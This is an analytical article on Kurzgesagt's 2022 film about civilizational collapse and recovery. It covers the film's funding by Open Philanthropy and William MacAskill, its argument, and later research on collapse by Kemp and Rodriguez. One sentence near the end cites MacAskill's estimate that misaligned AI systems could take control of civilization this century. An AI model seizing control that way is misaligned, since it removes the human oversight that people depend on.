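# Kurzgesagt's 2022 video "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?"

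## How the video came about, 2021 to August 2022

Kurzgesagt's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* (2022) is a short animated film about whether modern civilization could collapse and whether people could rebuild it. Kurzgesagt, a German studio with one of the largest science channels on YouTube, released it on 16 August 2022, the same day the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the moral importance of the far future. MacAskill made the film with the studio and sponsored it. The film concludes that humanity would probably recover even from a worldwide collapse, but that the risks are still too high to accept.

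MacAskill is one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of time and money. By August 2022, Kurzgesagt had been working for eight months with a large funder close to that movement. The funder's money was separate from MacAskill's sponsorship.

### The studio

Philipp Dettmer founded Kurzgesagt in Munich in 2013, shortly after graduating from the city's University of Applied Sciences. The name is German for "in a nutshell", and the first video explained evolution. The studio recounts its early history in *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*. Dettmer dropped out of high school as a teenager, returned to learning thanks to a teacher who taught by telling stories, and later started the channel as a passion project. He and a few university friends worked for clients by day and on the videos at night, 80 to 100 hours a week. The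 channel lost money for the first few years and broke even only in 2015. That year the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation gave it $570,000, so the studio already had experience with foundation funding when effective altruists became involved.

Kurzgesagt's films are flat, playful vector animations with small cartoon characters, many of them birds. Steve Taylor narrates them in English, and each has its own soundtrack. In *A little about us*, the studio says it aims to encourage "a science-based, humanist and optimistic worldview". Consistent with that aim, its film on the deaths of billions ends on a hopeful note.

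The critic Mell-Taylor (2022), in *The Inescapable Neoliberal Bias Behind 'Kurzgesagt — In a Nutshell'*, put the channel at over 17 million subscribers in January 2022, and the studio was advertising 20 million in 2023, so the channel had between 17 and 20 million in August 2022. By June 2026 the English channel had more than 25 million.

According to Kurzgesagt's *Our video process*, the team starts each video from books and research papers, always consults experts in the field, and prepares a source sheet. In 2019 the studio admitted that it had released some early videos without having experts check the scripts, and it took down two videos from 2015, one on addiction and one on the European refugee crisis.

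Kreuzer, a physicist who checks scripts for the studio, says it sends each script with specific instructions, such as to look over the translations on certain pages, check whether a principle is right, or find out whether a paper supports a statement. Kreuzer corrects the script, sends it back and stays available for questions. In Kreuzer's view, a checker need not be a top expert, because a general scientific understanding is often enough to notice that a sentence is wrong. Such checks should catch false statements but seem less likely to catch a one-sided selection of true ones, and a forecast about life after a global collapse depends heavily on which evidence is chosen. The studio linked the August film's own source sheet in the description, but the identity of whoever checked the script is not public.

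### MacAskill, his book and longtermism

In 2022 MacAskill was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford. He had helped to found 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, as well as Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought.

*What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States on 16 August 2022 and in Britain on 1 September. In it, MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that people today should treat making the far future go better as one of their most important moral aims. *What We Owe The Future EA April pre order campaign* offered people who pre-ordered the book a chance to meet him over Zoom. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, he told effective altruists that he hoped to use the launch "as a springboard for wider promotion of longtermism" by getting journalists and other influencers to talk about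 the idea. A film for an audience of Kurzgesagt's size fits that plan well.

The case for longtermism has three premises, and the first is that future people count. MacAskill gives the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards on the trail. If a child later cuts herself on them, the harm is the same whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. He claims that future people matter significantly, but not that everyone must be given equal weight. People may favour their family and friends, and they owe something to the contemporaries whose work benefits them.

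The next premise is that there could be very many future people. If humanity lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species, and the population stays at its present size, some 80 trillion people are still to come, ten thousand for every person alive today.

The last premise is that people now can affect those lives. MacAskill's example is carbon dioxide. Natural processes will take hundreds of thousands of years to return its concentration to the preindustrial level, so anyone who drives or flies already affects the far future. This premise is the hardest to turn into action, because people can know that their actions have very long-lasting effects without knowing which actions will have good ones. MacAskill concedes that working out long-run effects is very hard and offers the book as a start.

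He sees two ways to improve the future. One is to increase the amount of future life by ensuring that civilization survives. The other is to make that life better by changing civilization's course, for instance by improving its moral values before they become fixed. The August video is almost entirely about survival.

Longtermists define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's chance of a good long-term future. A global civilizational collapse, meaning the worldwide loss of the ability to make most industrial technology, may or may not be an existential catastrophe, depending on what follows. Humanity recovers if the survivors' descendants regain farming, industry and technical knowledge, however long that takes. A collapse is called unrecovered if humanity survives but never re-industrializes.

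A rough calculation shows why it matters so much to a longtermist whether civilization recovers from a collapse. If a war killed 99 percent of the eight billion people alive, with about 700,000 of humanity's million years left, the survivors' descendants might take 2,000 years to rebuild an industrial world of eight billion. Even if those 2,000 years counted for nothing, they would be less than 0.3 percent of the time remaining. If instead nobody ever rebuilt industry and the population settled at one billion, about what it was in 1800, seven-eighths of the human life possible in that future would be lost. The people who did live might live much as most people did two centuries ago, when average life expectancy was below thirty and more than 80 percent of the world was in extreme poverty.

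The war kills the same number of people in both histories, but by the longtermist's count, the history without recovery is roughly three hundred times worse. The exact inputs hardly matter, because even a recovery that took 20,000 years would mean losing less than 3 percent of the future.

This arithmetic counts lives that never begin as a loss, which is disputed in population ethics. MacAskill argues in the book that it is a moral loss if people whose lives would have been sufficiently good never exist. Someone who rejects his view would still see a gap between the two histories, because people in the world without industry live worse lives, but it would be much smaller. Anyone who accepts his view will want to know how likely recovery is, which MacAskill discusses in the book's sixth chapter and Kurzgesagt in the film.

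### Open Philanthropy's three contracts

Kurzgesagt's connection with effective altruism began before the book launch, through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker close to the movement. Open Philanthropy has paid the studio under three contracts and published a page about each, which it does not usually do for contractor agreements.

The first grant, made in December 2021, was €2,413,800 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*. It was for videos "on topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future". Kurzgesagt also intended to use the money to translate existing videos into other languages. The euro figure is the better one to quote because Open Philanthropy has published two different dollar conversions, $2,855,224 and $2,649,936.

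A second contract, in March 2022, provided €2,658,344 (about $2.98 million) for short videos on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Its stated purpose was looser than the first contract's. According to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*, only "some" of the material was to deal with effective altruism and the long-run future.

The third grant, in May 2023, was for €1.6 million (about $1.7 million), again for videos on those topics. Open Philanthropy placed it within its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". It hoped the films would lead more people to work on these risks, as well as inform the public.

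The contracts total about €6.67 million. Roughly €5.07 million of that was in place before August 2022. The last contract came nine months after the film, so it could not have contributed to it.

### "The Last Human"

The first prominent result of Kurzgesagt's partnership with Open Philanthropy was *The Last Human* (2022), released on 28 June, seven weeks before the video on collapse. On its website, in *The Last Human on Earth*, Kurzgesagt names Open Philanthropy as the sponsor and gives their shared interest in the far future as the reason.

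The film is a longer and more exuberant version of MacAskill's second premise. In the transcript in Coconote's *The Future of Humanity*, the narrator first says that about 117 billion people have been born so far and some 7 percent of them are alive now, then asks how many are still to come and works through three scenarios.

If humans never leave Earth and last a million years as a species, they have about 800,000 years left. At 125 million births a year, that makes 100 trillion people, around 850 times as many as have ever lived. (MacAskill's 80 trillion comes from much the same assumptions, but with a constant population instead of a constant number of births.) If humans match the longest-lived mammals and last ten million years, the total rises to 1.2 quadrillion.

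In the next scenario, people spread through the solar system and live in artificial habitats built from asteroid material. The narrator gives no firm total, only "orders of magnitude more", and adds that a species spread over many worlds is much harder to wipe out.

Finally, people settle the galaxy. If 100 million people were born around each of 100 billion stars every year for 10 billion years, there would be 10²⁹ lives.

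The narrator warns at the start that the estimates need a "gigantic grain of salt", and most of the inputs are guesses. But even on the lowest estimate, almost everyone who will ever live is yet to be born, provided humanity does not destroy itself first. Kurzgesagt presents this as a reason for hope, because it puts people today near the beginning of human history. It also sees a responsibility to future people, who depend entirely on those alive now.

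At the end of the video, Kurzgesagt announced channels in six more languages: Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. It thanked Open Philanthropy for supporting the expansion and promised more projects together. The video's description referred viewers who wanted to learn more about longtermism to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill had co-founded. By May 2024 the video had about 12.4 million views.

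### Who paid for the August film

On the day the video came out, GabeM introduced it in a post of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum as Kurzgesagt's second video on longtermism and a partnership with MacAskill. It builds on "The Last Human", which is about how much future there might be, by looking at one way that future could be lost.

But they had different sponsors. Kurzgesagt's description of the August film, reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog as *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* (2022), names "the author, Will MacAskill" as the sponsor and thanks him for the support. In VoiceTube's transcript of the film, the narrator never mentions Open Philanthropy, but says at the end that the studio made the video "together with Will MacAskill" and recommends his book at some length.

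The contracts therefore don't establish that this was an Open Philanthropy film, though some of the grantmaker's money may have gone into it. The two-year contract from December 2021 was still running in August 2022 and covered this kind of subject, and Open Philanthropy did not list the individual videos it paid for. How much MacAskill paid is not public either, nor is whether the money was his own or came from a budget for promoting the book. On its current page for partners, *Let's create together!*, Kurzgesagt offers credited sponsorship to anyone who covers a video's production costs, and it sells advertising spots at the end of videos separately. It is not known whether MacAskill's 2022 arrangement followed that model.

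His part in the script is less clear. "Together with" could mean that he wrote passages, commented on drafts, or looked over a script the studio had based on his book. The script clearly draws on the book. MacAskill compares humanity to an imprudent teenager with most of life still ahead, and the narrator closes the argument with a teenager driving drunk without a seat belt. The film's advice to leave easily accessible coal in the ground as insurance for a future recovery is also in the book. These parallels show where the ideas came from, but a scriptwriter with an advance copy could have produced all of them. There is no public record of how much MacAskill wrote or whether he had any right to approve the script. This mattered more a few months later, when critics began to ask whether funders were shaping Kurzgesagt's videos.

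## What the video argues

The first half of the video is about how past civilizations ended and what would be lost in a worldwide collapse. In the second half, the narrator asks whether the few survivors of an enormous disaster could rebuild.

### From Rome to the whole world

In VoiceTube's transcript, the narrator begins with the Roman Empire at its height, when it had about 30 percent of the world's population. Its citizens had concrete, central heating, double glazing, banks and international trade, and Rome was the first city to reach a million inhabitants. The empire then collapsed, "first slowly then suddenly". The 30 percent figure is a high estimate. Others that MacAskill cites in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future are closer to 25 percent.

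Kurzgesagt defines a civilization as a complex society with specialized labour, social classes and ruling institutions. Its people share a dominant language and culture, farm to feed large cities, and often build monuments. According to the narrator, almost all civilizations end, after 340 years on average (MacAskill's exact figure is 336). When one collapses, its institutions lose the power to organize people, knowledge disappears, living standards fall and violence rises. It may then vanish, stronger neighbours may absorb it, or something new may emerge, sometimes with more primitive technology.

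This is a broad definition of a civilization's end. People absorbed by their neighbours lose their institutions but may keep all their technology. The rest of the video is about something narrower and much worse, the loss of industrial technology everywhere. The narrator connects the two by analogy, saying that Europeans once forgot how to build indoor plumbing and make cement, so people today might lose smartphones and laser eye surgery. The video doesn't use the 340-year average after that. The average describes many separate civilizations, most of which had others around them, so we can't infer from it how long a single global civilization should last.

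The narrator says that several civilizations may still exist side by side, but that together they also form one global civilization, which is "more vulnerable in some ways than past empires" because its parts depend so heavily on each other. For example, billions of people rely on engineered crops, machinery and fertilizer for food, and most people alive today would die without industrial farming.

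An even greater risk is that the destruction is so severe that nobody can ever re-industrialize. The narrator calls this a possible existential catastrophe, lists the knowledge, art and joys that would be lost with future generations, and then asks how likely all of this is.

### Recoveries so far

The video first argues from history that civilizations have collapsed regularly, but no collapse has derailed the world as a whole. When Rome fell, the Aksumite Empire in East Africa, Teotihuacan in Mexico and the Byzantine Empire all carried on. The video adds that no pandemic, natural disaster or war has killed "much more than 10%" of humanity. The word "much" is needed because, on one popular estimate in What We Owe The Future, Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than a tenth of the people then alive, compared with 2.6 percent for the Second World War. MacAskill warns that such figures for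 earlier centuries are very uncertain.

The Black Death killed a third of Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population. The population recovered within two centuries, and the Industrial Revolution began two centuries later. The narrator concludes that the plague did little long-run damage to Europe's economy and technology. MacAskill cites some economic historians who argue that it sped up growth. With more land for each survivor, labour became more valuable and wages more than doubled, which gave people a stronger reason to invest and innovate.

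The video's other case is Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed 140,000 people and at least partly burned or flattened 90 percent of the city. Its population recovered within a decade and is now 1.2 million. MacAskill's figures support this, with estimates of 255,000 to 343,000 people before the bombing and 357,000 by 1955. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he adds that a streetcar line was running within three days and 30 percent of homes had power within two weeks. But he admits in a note that he chose examples of strikingly quick recovery, and that photographs taken years after the war still show large parts of the city in ruins. The video leaves out both the repairs and this admission.

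The narrator then concedes that the past may be a poor guide. An all-out nuclear war could kill billions of people and cause a nuclear winter, a long cooling of the climate that occurs when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. It is also becoming possible to engineer viruses as contagious as the coronavirus and as deadly as Ebola. A collapse caused by people might therefore be much worse than any natural disaster so far.

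The nuclear claim depends heavily on the cooling. MacAskill's notes include one estimate of 51 million deaths from an all-out war between Russia and NATO, and others of hundreds of millions, so a toll in the billions would have to come mostly from the famine afterwards. MacAskill calls the models of nuclear winter controversial, but the narrator doesn't mention this.

If disasters on this scale are possible, the historical cases prove much less than they seem to. Europe recovered from losing a third of its people, but that is weak evidence that the world could recover from losing nearly everyone. The second half of the video therefore makes a separate argument for that case.

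### If 99 percent of people died

The narrator supposes that 99 percent of the population has died and asks whether civilization would "collapse forever". The narrator doesn't specify the cause of death, though it would matter a great deal. A pandemic would not damage buildings or change the weather, while a nuclear winter would ruin harvests for years.

Food comes first. About a billion people work in agriculture, so the narrator says it is "virtually guaranteed" that many of the survivors would know how to produce food. The sum behind this is short:

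- 1 percent of 8 billion people is 80 million survivors.
- 1 billion farm workers among 8 billion people is one person in eight.
- One-eighth of 80 million is 10 million surviving farm workers.

The last step assumes that farm workers would die at the same rate as everyone else, which is probably wrong. Farmers would be more likely than other people to survive a war that destroyed cities, and less likely to survive a famine in poor farming regions. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption. If farm workers were only a tenth as likely to survive as other people, the 80 million survivors would still include about 1.1 million of them.

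It is harder to say whether surviving farmers could work without fuel, fertilizer or bought seed than to say how many there would be. Many farmers today do work on a small scale. According to MacAskill, about two-thirds of the developing world's three billion rural people live in households that farm plots of less than two hectares.

Survivors would also inherit modern crops, so they wouldn't have to repeat thousands of years of breeding. Maize is ten times bigger than its wild ancestor, and ancient tomatoes were the size of today's peas.

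Rebuilding industry would be harder. Many high-tech industries work only because demand is huge and supply chains span continents, so even if every factory survived, technology would still go a long way backwards. The narrator replies that the survivors would have plenty of time. Industrialization first came 12,000 years after the start of farming, so doing it again "shouldn't be that hard", at least "on evolutionary timescales". On those timescales, recovery could take longer than all of recorded history and still be short compared with the lifespan of a species.

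Fuel is the one serious obstacle to recovery that the narrator names. The Industrial Revolution ran on easily accessible coal, and if people burn all of it now, their descendants may find it harder to recover. The narrator therefore recommends leaving such coal in the ground as "civilization insurance", and mentions the climate only in passing, as a further reason. In *William MacAskill*, a review of the book, Clover (2022) expected many readers to find it absurd, or at least too abstract, to defend decarbonisation partly by arguing that a collapsed society might need the fuel.

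The last resource is knowledge. Survivors would lose a lot of institutional know-how, along with data on hard drives nobody could read. But much of the knowledge in the world's 2.6 million libraries would survive. People would know what had once been possible, and they could take apart the machines they found to learn how they worked.

The case for recovery is better if recovery is fairly quick, because much of this inheritance may not last. Seeds can last as long as people keep sowing them, but books and machines are most useful in the first decades, and MacAskill notes that modern reinforced concrete starts to degrade after only twenty years. If rebuilding took thousands of years, most of it would have to happen without the things that are supposed to make it easier, unless people copied the books and kept the skills alive.

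### The argument as a whole

The narrator concludes that humanity would probably recover from a collapse, though many people might die or suffer terribly, and adds that "given the stakes, the risks are still unnervingly high". The narrator then compares humanity to a drunk teenage driver, and says that there is still time to prepare for these risks and reduce them, but that people "just need to actually do it".

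Put as premises and conclusions, the argument runs:

1. A global collapse would kill most people alive today.
2. If the survivors' descendants never re-industrialized, it would also cost humanity most of its future.
3. Humanity has recovered from every disaster so far, but none killed much more than a tenth of the world's people.
4. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill far more.
5. Even if 99 percent died, the survivors would have farmers, good crops, libraries, machines to copy and a very long time. They would also have coal, if people now leave enough of it.
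6. So humanity would probably recover even from a disaster of that size.
7. A global collapse would still be terrible, and the chance of one is too high.
8. So people should act now to reduce the risk.

Almost all of the evidence in the second half supports step 6. Step 7 includes a claim about how likely a collapse is, but the narrator offers little support for it beyond the existence of nuclear weapons and the growing danger of pandemics. The title asks whether civilization is on the brink of collapse, and the narrator asks how likely a collapse is but instead answers whether people could recover from one, a mismatch that many viewers noticed. The narrator gives no probability for collapse or recovery, saying only that recovery "seems likely" and the risks are "unnervingly high", which viewers could interpret in very different ways.

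In a note to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill puts the chance of a catastrophe this century that returns the world to preindustrial technology at around 1 percent. He puts the chance of recovering from it at 95 percent or more with today's natural resources, and below 90 percent if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Multiplying these gives a chance of at most 1 in 2,000 that civilization collapses and doesn't recover, or more than 1 in 1,000 if those fuels are gone. He stresses that the uncertainty is extraordinary and that reasonable people could have very different views.

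By those numbers, civilization is not on the brink of collapse. But MacAskill also estimates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe this century that kills billions of people, though most such catastrophes wouldn't return the world to preindustrial technology. That 10 percent estimate supports the word "unnervingly" better than anything in the film does.

### Future generations

The video presents the loss of future generations as what is at stake, but it never uses the word "longtermism" or explains why people who might never exist should count.

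As The New York Review of Books recounts, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would also prevent future generations from existing. His comparison assumes that the surviving 1 percent could rebuild, an assumption the video in effect defends.

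The film also relies on MacAskill's view that a good life that never begins is a loss. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill acknowledged that preventing extinction doesn't benefit future people, but only makes their existence possible. He defended the view by asking why, if it would be wrong to create someone whose whole life was intense suffering, it wouldn't be good to create someone whose every day was as good as your best one. Some people accept the first claim but reject the second, and MacAskill called the subject one of the hardest in moral philosophy. The film's narrator lists the art and joys that would be lost, but doesn't argue for the view.

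Most of the film's argument doesn't depend on the premise, though. A viewer who cares only about people alive today still has reason to prevent a disaster that would kill most of them. The advice about coal depends most on caring about future people, because if industry took centuries to return, nobody alive now would benefit from the coal we had saved. Even that advice doesn't require believing that the far future matters more than everything else. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was confident the far future should be one of society's priorities, but less happy to defend in public the stronger view that it is the most important one.

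### The closing promotion

In recommending MacAskill's book, the narrator picks out some of its "pretty counter intuitive arguments":

- The risks from new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology are at least as grave as those from climate change.
- The world contains too few people, not too many.
- Everyday actions like recycling or refusing to fly matter little compared with where people donate or what career they choose.

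The video argues for none of these, although the engineered viruses shown earlier give viewers some idea of the danger from synthetic biology. AI appears nowhere else in the script. MacAskill put the chance that misaligned AI systems take control of civilization this century at around 3 percent, three times his figure for a return to preindustrial technology, but he treated AI takeover separately from collapse.

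The film comes closest to telling individual viewers what to do in its claim about donations and careers. Its only specific advice before that is to stop using easily accessible coal, which is mainly up to governments and energy companies. The narrator ends the promotion by saying that people together can build a flourishing world for "thousands or millions of generations", then advertises a world map poster from Kurzgesagt's shop as a remedy for existential dread.

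### The book's chapter and another film of it

Kurzgesagt kept most of the main examples from MacAskill's chapter on collapse. What it left out was mostly detail and doubt.

The largest cut is climate change, which the video mentions only in connection with coal and the book. MacAskill considers whether extreme warming could bring down civilization and, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), finds it hard to see how it could do so directly. He expects terrible harm to farming and outdoor work in the tropics, but thinks richer countries could adapt and temperate regions would suffer much less.

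The book is also more specific about what might survive a nuclear war. Australia's farms produce six times as many calories as Australians consume, and New Zealand's farms produce four times as many as New Zealanders consume. At least 230,000 libraries are in countries that have no defence alliance with a nuclear power. This figure is more useful than the film's 2.6 million because a war could destroy most of the other libraries.

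MacAskill's notes also give reasons for doubt. The world had about eighty million people in 2500 BC, which suggests that a population that small can sustain a civilization. But his colleague Matthew van der Merwe pointed out that a population that has suddenly shrunk to that size is different from one that has always been small. MacAskill weighed twenty kilograms when he was six and was healthy, but he would die if his weight fell to that now. Small populations can also lose knowledge. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually stopped making bone tools and eating fish.

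A society might also struggle to industrialize again after a collapse. By 1500, people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years and were not close to industrializing, and nobody knows whether they would have on their own. Industrialization may be very difficult, and if so, the 12,000 years it took the first time may be a poor guide to how long it would take again. MacAskill still expects a society after a collapse to face fewer barriers, because it would probably have access to knowledge of how industry works.

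Kurzgesagt also dropped the possibility that a rebuilt civilization collapses again, which MacAskill illustrates with a simple calculation. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that a civilization at today's level of technology has a 1 percent chance of collapsing within a century, and gives a 10 percent probability to a more dangerous world in which the chance is 40 percent. The overall chance of collapse is then about 5 percent. If civilization does collapse, the probability of the more dangerous world rises to 82 percent, and the chance of a second collapse once people have rebuilt is about 33 percent. MacAskill says more realistic assumptions would give a smaller jump, but the chance would still rise. People would still be at risk after recovering, and might have to rebuild a second time without easily accessible coal.

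A Happier World, a channel that makes videos for effective altruists, turned the same chapter into a film. Its script is shorter but clearer on several points. The channel uses "collapse" only for the loss of industrial technology, while Kurzgesagt also uses it for the fall of Rome. It admits that the likelihood of a global collapse is hard to predict, says that recovery could take centuries, and presents the book as a case for caring about the long-term future. It also adds the Bronze Age collapse, which isn't in the book. Between 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite civilization fell, and Egypt and Assyria were left much weaker.

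It says no past disaster killed more than 20 percent of the world's population, a looser limit than Kurzgesagt's "much more than 10%". It also contradicts its own definition of collapse. The narrator asks whether the deaths of 99 percent of people would lead to a collapse, answers "Probably not!", and then discusses whether the survivors could re-industrialize. If they had to re-industrialize, they would already have lost the technology whose loss defines a collapse. Kurzgesagt avoids this contradiction by asking only whether the collapse would last forever.

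## Does the case for recovery hold? Research before the video and since

### Where the 340 years come from

The film's most precise historical claim is that civilizations last 340 years on average. The figure almost certainly comes from Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Kemp charted ancient civilizations for BBC Future in 2019, and *The Lifespans of Ancient Civilizations* puts their average lifespan at 336 years, the same figure MacAskill gives.

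In *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?*, the article that accompanied the chart, Kemp defined a civilization as a society with farming, several cities, military dominance in its region and a continuous political structure. He took his dates from two studies of empires up to AD 600 and from an informal, crowd-sourced survey that he amended. He warned that there was no strict definition of a civilization and no overall database of when civilizations began and ended, but the video repeats the number without this warning.

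Requiring a continuous political structure means that a civilization ends when its government does. Rome lasted about 500 years if we count from Augustus to the last western emperor in 476. It lasted about 1,500 if we include the eastern half of the empire, and nearly 2,000 if we also include the Republic. All three figures are defensible, and the average depends on many such choices.

Kemp, who calls the 2019 list incomplete, has since built a better one. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) covers more than 440 states over roughly 5,000 years. He counts states because they are easier to date than civilizations, but his dates summarize expert opinion because historians often don't define what they mean by the end of a state. Some of the ends are total collapses, while others are coups or changes like Rome's from republic to empire. He left out 30 candidates, including the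 Maya, because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended.

The estimated average lifespan has hardly changed since the video. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) puts it at 326 years for states in general, but only 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres. He adds that most states did not end in societal collapse, which he defines as government, economy and population all breaking down together, fairly quickly and for a long time. The film's figure is therefore about right for how long governments last, but its description of what follows, with lost knowledge and rising violence, fits only a minority of cases.

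An average also can't show whether states become more fragile as they age, so researchers use survival analysis. For each age, they take all the states that reached it and calculate what share ended soon afterwards. If that share were the same at every age, an average life of 336 years would imply about a one in four chance of ending in any given century. An earlier study of 42 empires did find a constant risk. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues including Kemp, found instead that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.

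They studied 324 pre-modern states, according to the University of Exeter, which says the idea for the study came from Kemp's BBC chart. In an article that the Bangladesh Post reprinted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, the researchers report the same pattern in a second database of 291 polities. They suggest environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity as possible causes, but the lifespans alone can't show which is responsible.

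### Whether collapse made people worse off

The film says living standards fall when a civilization collapses, but Kemp thinks they often rose for ordinary people. In *The rewards of ruin*, he relies largely on skeletons, because taller people with fewer bone lesions and less tooth decay were probably better fed and healthier. Men in the eastern Mediterranean grew taller after the Bronze Age empires fell. Under Roman rule, people in Italy ended up 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Heights rose across continental Europe after the empire fell.

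Kemp's explanation is that farmers no longer handed over grain as tax, so they had more to eat and could vary their crops. People also left crowded cities, where diseases spread, and workers became scarce enough to bargain for better wages. He suspects that many death estimates are too high because archaeologists struggle to distinguish people who died from people who moved. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but many residents left when the free grain stopped.

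Skeletons have limits as evidence. Kemp acknowledges that those who died in a collapse don't benefit from the survivors' better diet. He also takes opposite changes in height as signs of better living. After the Black Death men grew taller and women shorter, which he explains by arguing that well-fed girls reach puberty earlier and stop growing sooner. That may well be right, but it means we can't judge living conditions from height alone. Still, the evidence is enough to doubt the film's general statement.

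Kemp is much gloomier about the next collapse. CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019) introduces an essay in which he drew this contrast three years before the video. In his BBC article he compares civilization to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb. When an early state fell, its subjects could often go back to simple farming or foraging. Most people now are far removed from producing food, a changing climate may ruin simple farming, and governments have nuclear weapons. The effects of a collapse also depend on the quality of the state. By Kemp's account, most measures of well-being in Somalia improved after its government fell in 1991, but he wouldn't expect the same in Denmark, whose citizens get much more from their state.

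Kemp therefore thinks that any collapse now risks being permanent. Kurzgesagt in effect answers that survivors would still have much of what they needed to rebuild, such as modern crops, libraries and machines to copy. Pre-industrial history can't show which view is right, because people then had no industrial society to lose or salvage.

### What past recoveries can show

Hiroshima was one city, and it had help from the rest of Japan, which still had farms, railways and workers despite the war damage. Failed states today also have help. In NZCity's *Why do societies collapse and what does it mean for us?* (2025), Kemp says that collapses like those of Somalia and Afghanistan tend to be short because outside resources quickly prop up a new state. After a global collapse, there would be no outside resources to draw on.

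Some population losses were more severe than the ones in the film. Kemp cites archaeological estimates that Babylonia lost up to 75 percent of its population at the end of the Bronze Age, and Greece 40 to 60 percent, though he thinks such figures are probably exaggerated. Both regions eventually recovered, which is better evidence for the film's case than the Black Death. But a 75 percent loss leaves twenty-five times as many survivors as a 99 percent loss.

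Some places never recovered. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, was a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people about a thousand years ago. Kemp recounts that it lost half its population within fifty years, and that just over a century later the city and a large area around it were empty. The film can treat this as a local failure because other societies carried on elsewhere, but in a global collapse there would be no such societies.

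The claim that the Black Death helped Europe is also disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains disappeared within a century. The plague struck countries across Europe, but the Industrial Revolution began only in Britain.

The record of past recoveries is also subject to a selection effect, because if an earlier disaster had permanently prevented industry, there would be no industrial society to look back on it. Suppose many worlds each face ten disasters, and each disaster has a 1 percent chance of ending progress for good. About 90 percent of the worlds would come through all ten. If the chance were 50 percent each time, only about one world in a thousand would. In both cases, people living in an industrial world would look back and see ten recoveries out of ten. The unbroken record is therefore weaker evidence that recovery is likely than it seems, though people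 can still learn from how close the disasters came to ending progress and how long each recovery took.

### Rodriguez's estimate

Luisa Rodriguez's draft is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on recovery. She wrote it between October 2019 and April 2020, with funding from the Forethought Foundation and guidance from MacAskill, so it is not an independent check on his book. She published it more than two years later, still incomplete, with a warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong.

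Rodriguez starts from a worse position than the film does, with the survivors' descendants having lost farming as well as industry. She thinks farming would probably return within years if the climate allowed it, because people invented it independently in several places after the last glacial period. Industry is harder to judge because it arose only once. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of advantages, so Rodriguez tries two assumptions. In the first, industry takes 10,000 years on average to follow farming. In the second, Britain was so lucky that only one rerun of history in ten would have industrialized as early, and the average wait is 90,000 years.

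She then estimates how much faster things would go the second time:

| What would change the speed | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover machines, metal and buildings | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge, mainly from books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

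Multiplied together, these make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. The wait falls to between 100 and 3,700 years under the first assumption, and between 1,000 and 33,000 years under the second.

The last step is to estimate the chance that industry would return before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killed everyone. Researchers infer from how long the genus *Homo* has survived that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, if industry takes T years on average to return and both events come at random, the chance that industry returns first is 870,000 / (870,000 + T). That is 97 percent when T is 30,000 years and 99.99 percent when T is 100 years, which matches the range Rodriguez gives.

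The largest factor in the table is institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the longest wait would be about 165,000 years, and the chance of recovery would still be 84 percent. The result is more sensitive to the extinction rate. When she instead uses 1 in 14,000 per year, a much looser upper limit based only on the record of *Homo sapiens*, the chance of recovery falls as low as 32 percent. The true rate is probably far below that limit.

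A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out the possibility that people survive but stay poor forever and never industrialize. This could happen if population grew as fast as harvests did, leaving no surplus, and if farmers close to starvation couldn't risk trying anything new.

Rodriguez expects books and leftover technology to get people out of such a trap. She cites a machinist who built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap in the 1980s. She also counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. That partly answers the worry that the film's libraries would rot before anyone could use them.

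But people have also lost skills while the things built with them were still standing. Europeans had the Pantheon and the Colosseum, yet by Rodriguez's account they mostly couldn't build in concrete again until 1824. She replies that modern survivors would have books. But Europeans also had a treatise by Vitruvius that described Roman concrete, and monks kept copying it. Written instructions help, but a lot of practical skill has to be learned from someone who already has it.

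By the time Rodriguez published the draft, she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote it, mainly because of extreme climate change.

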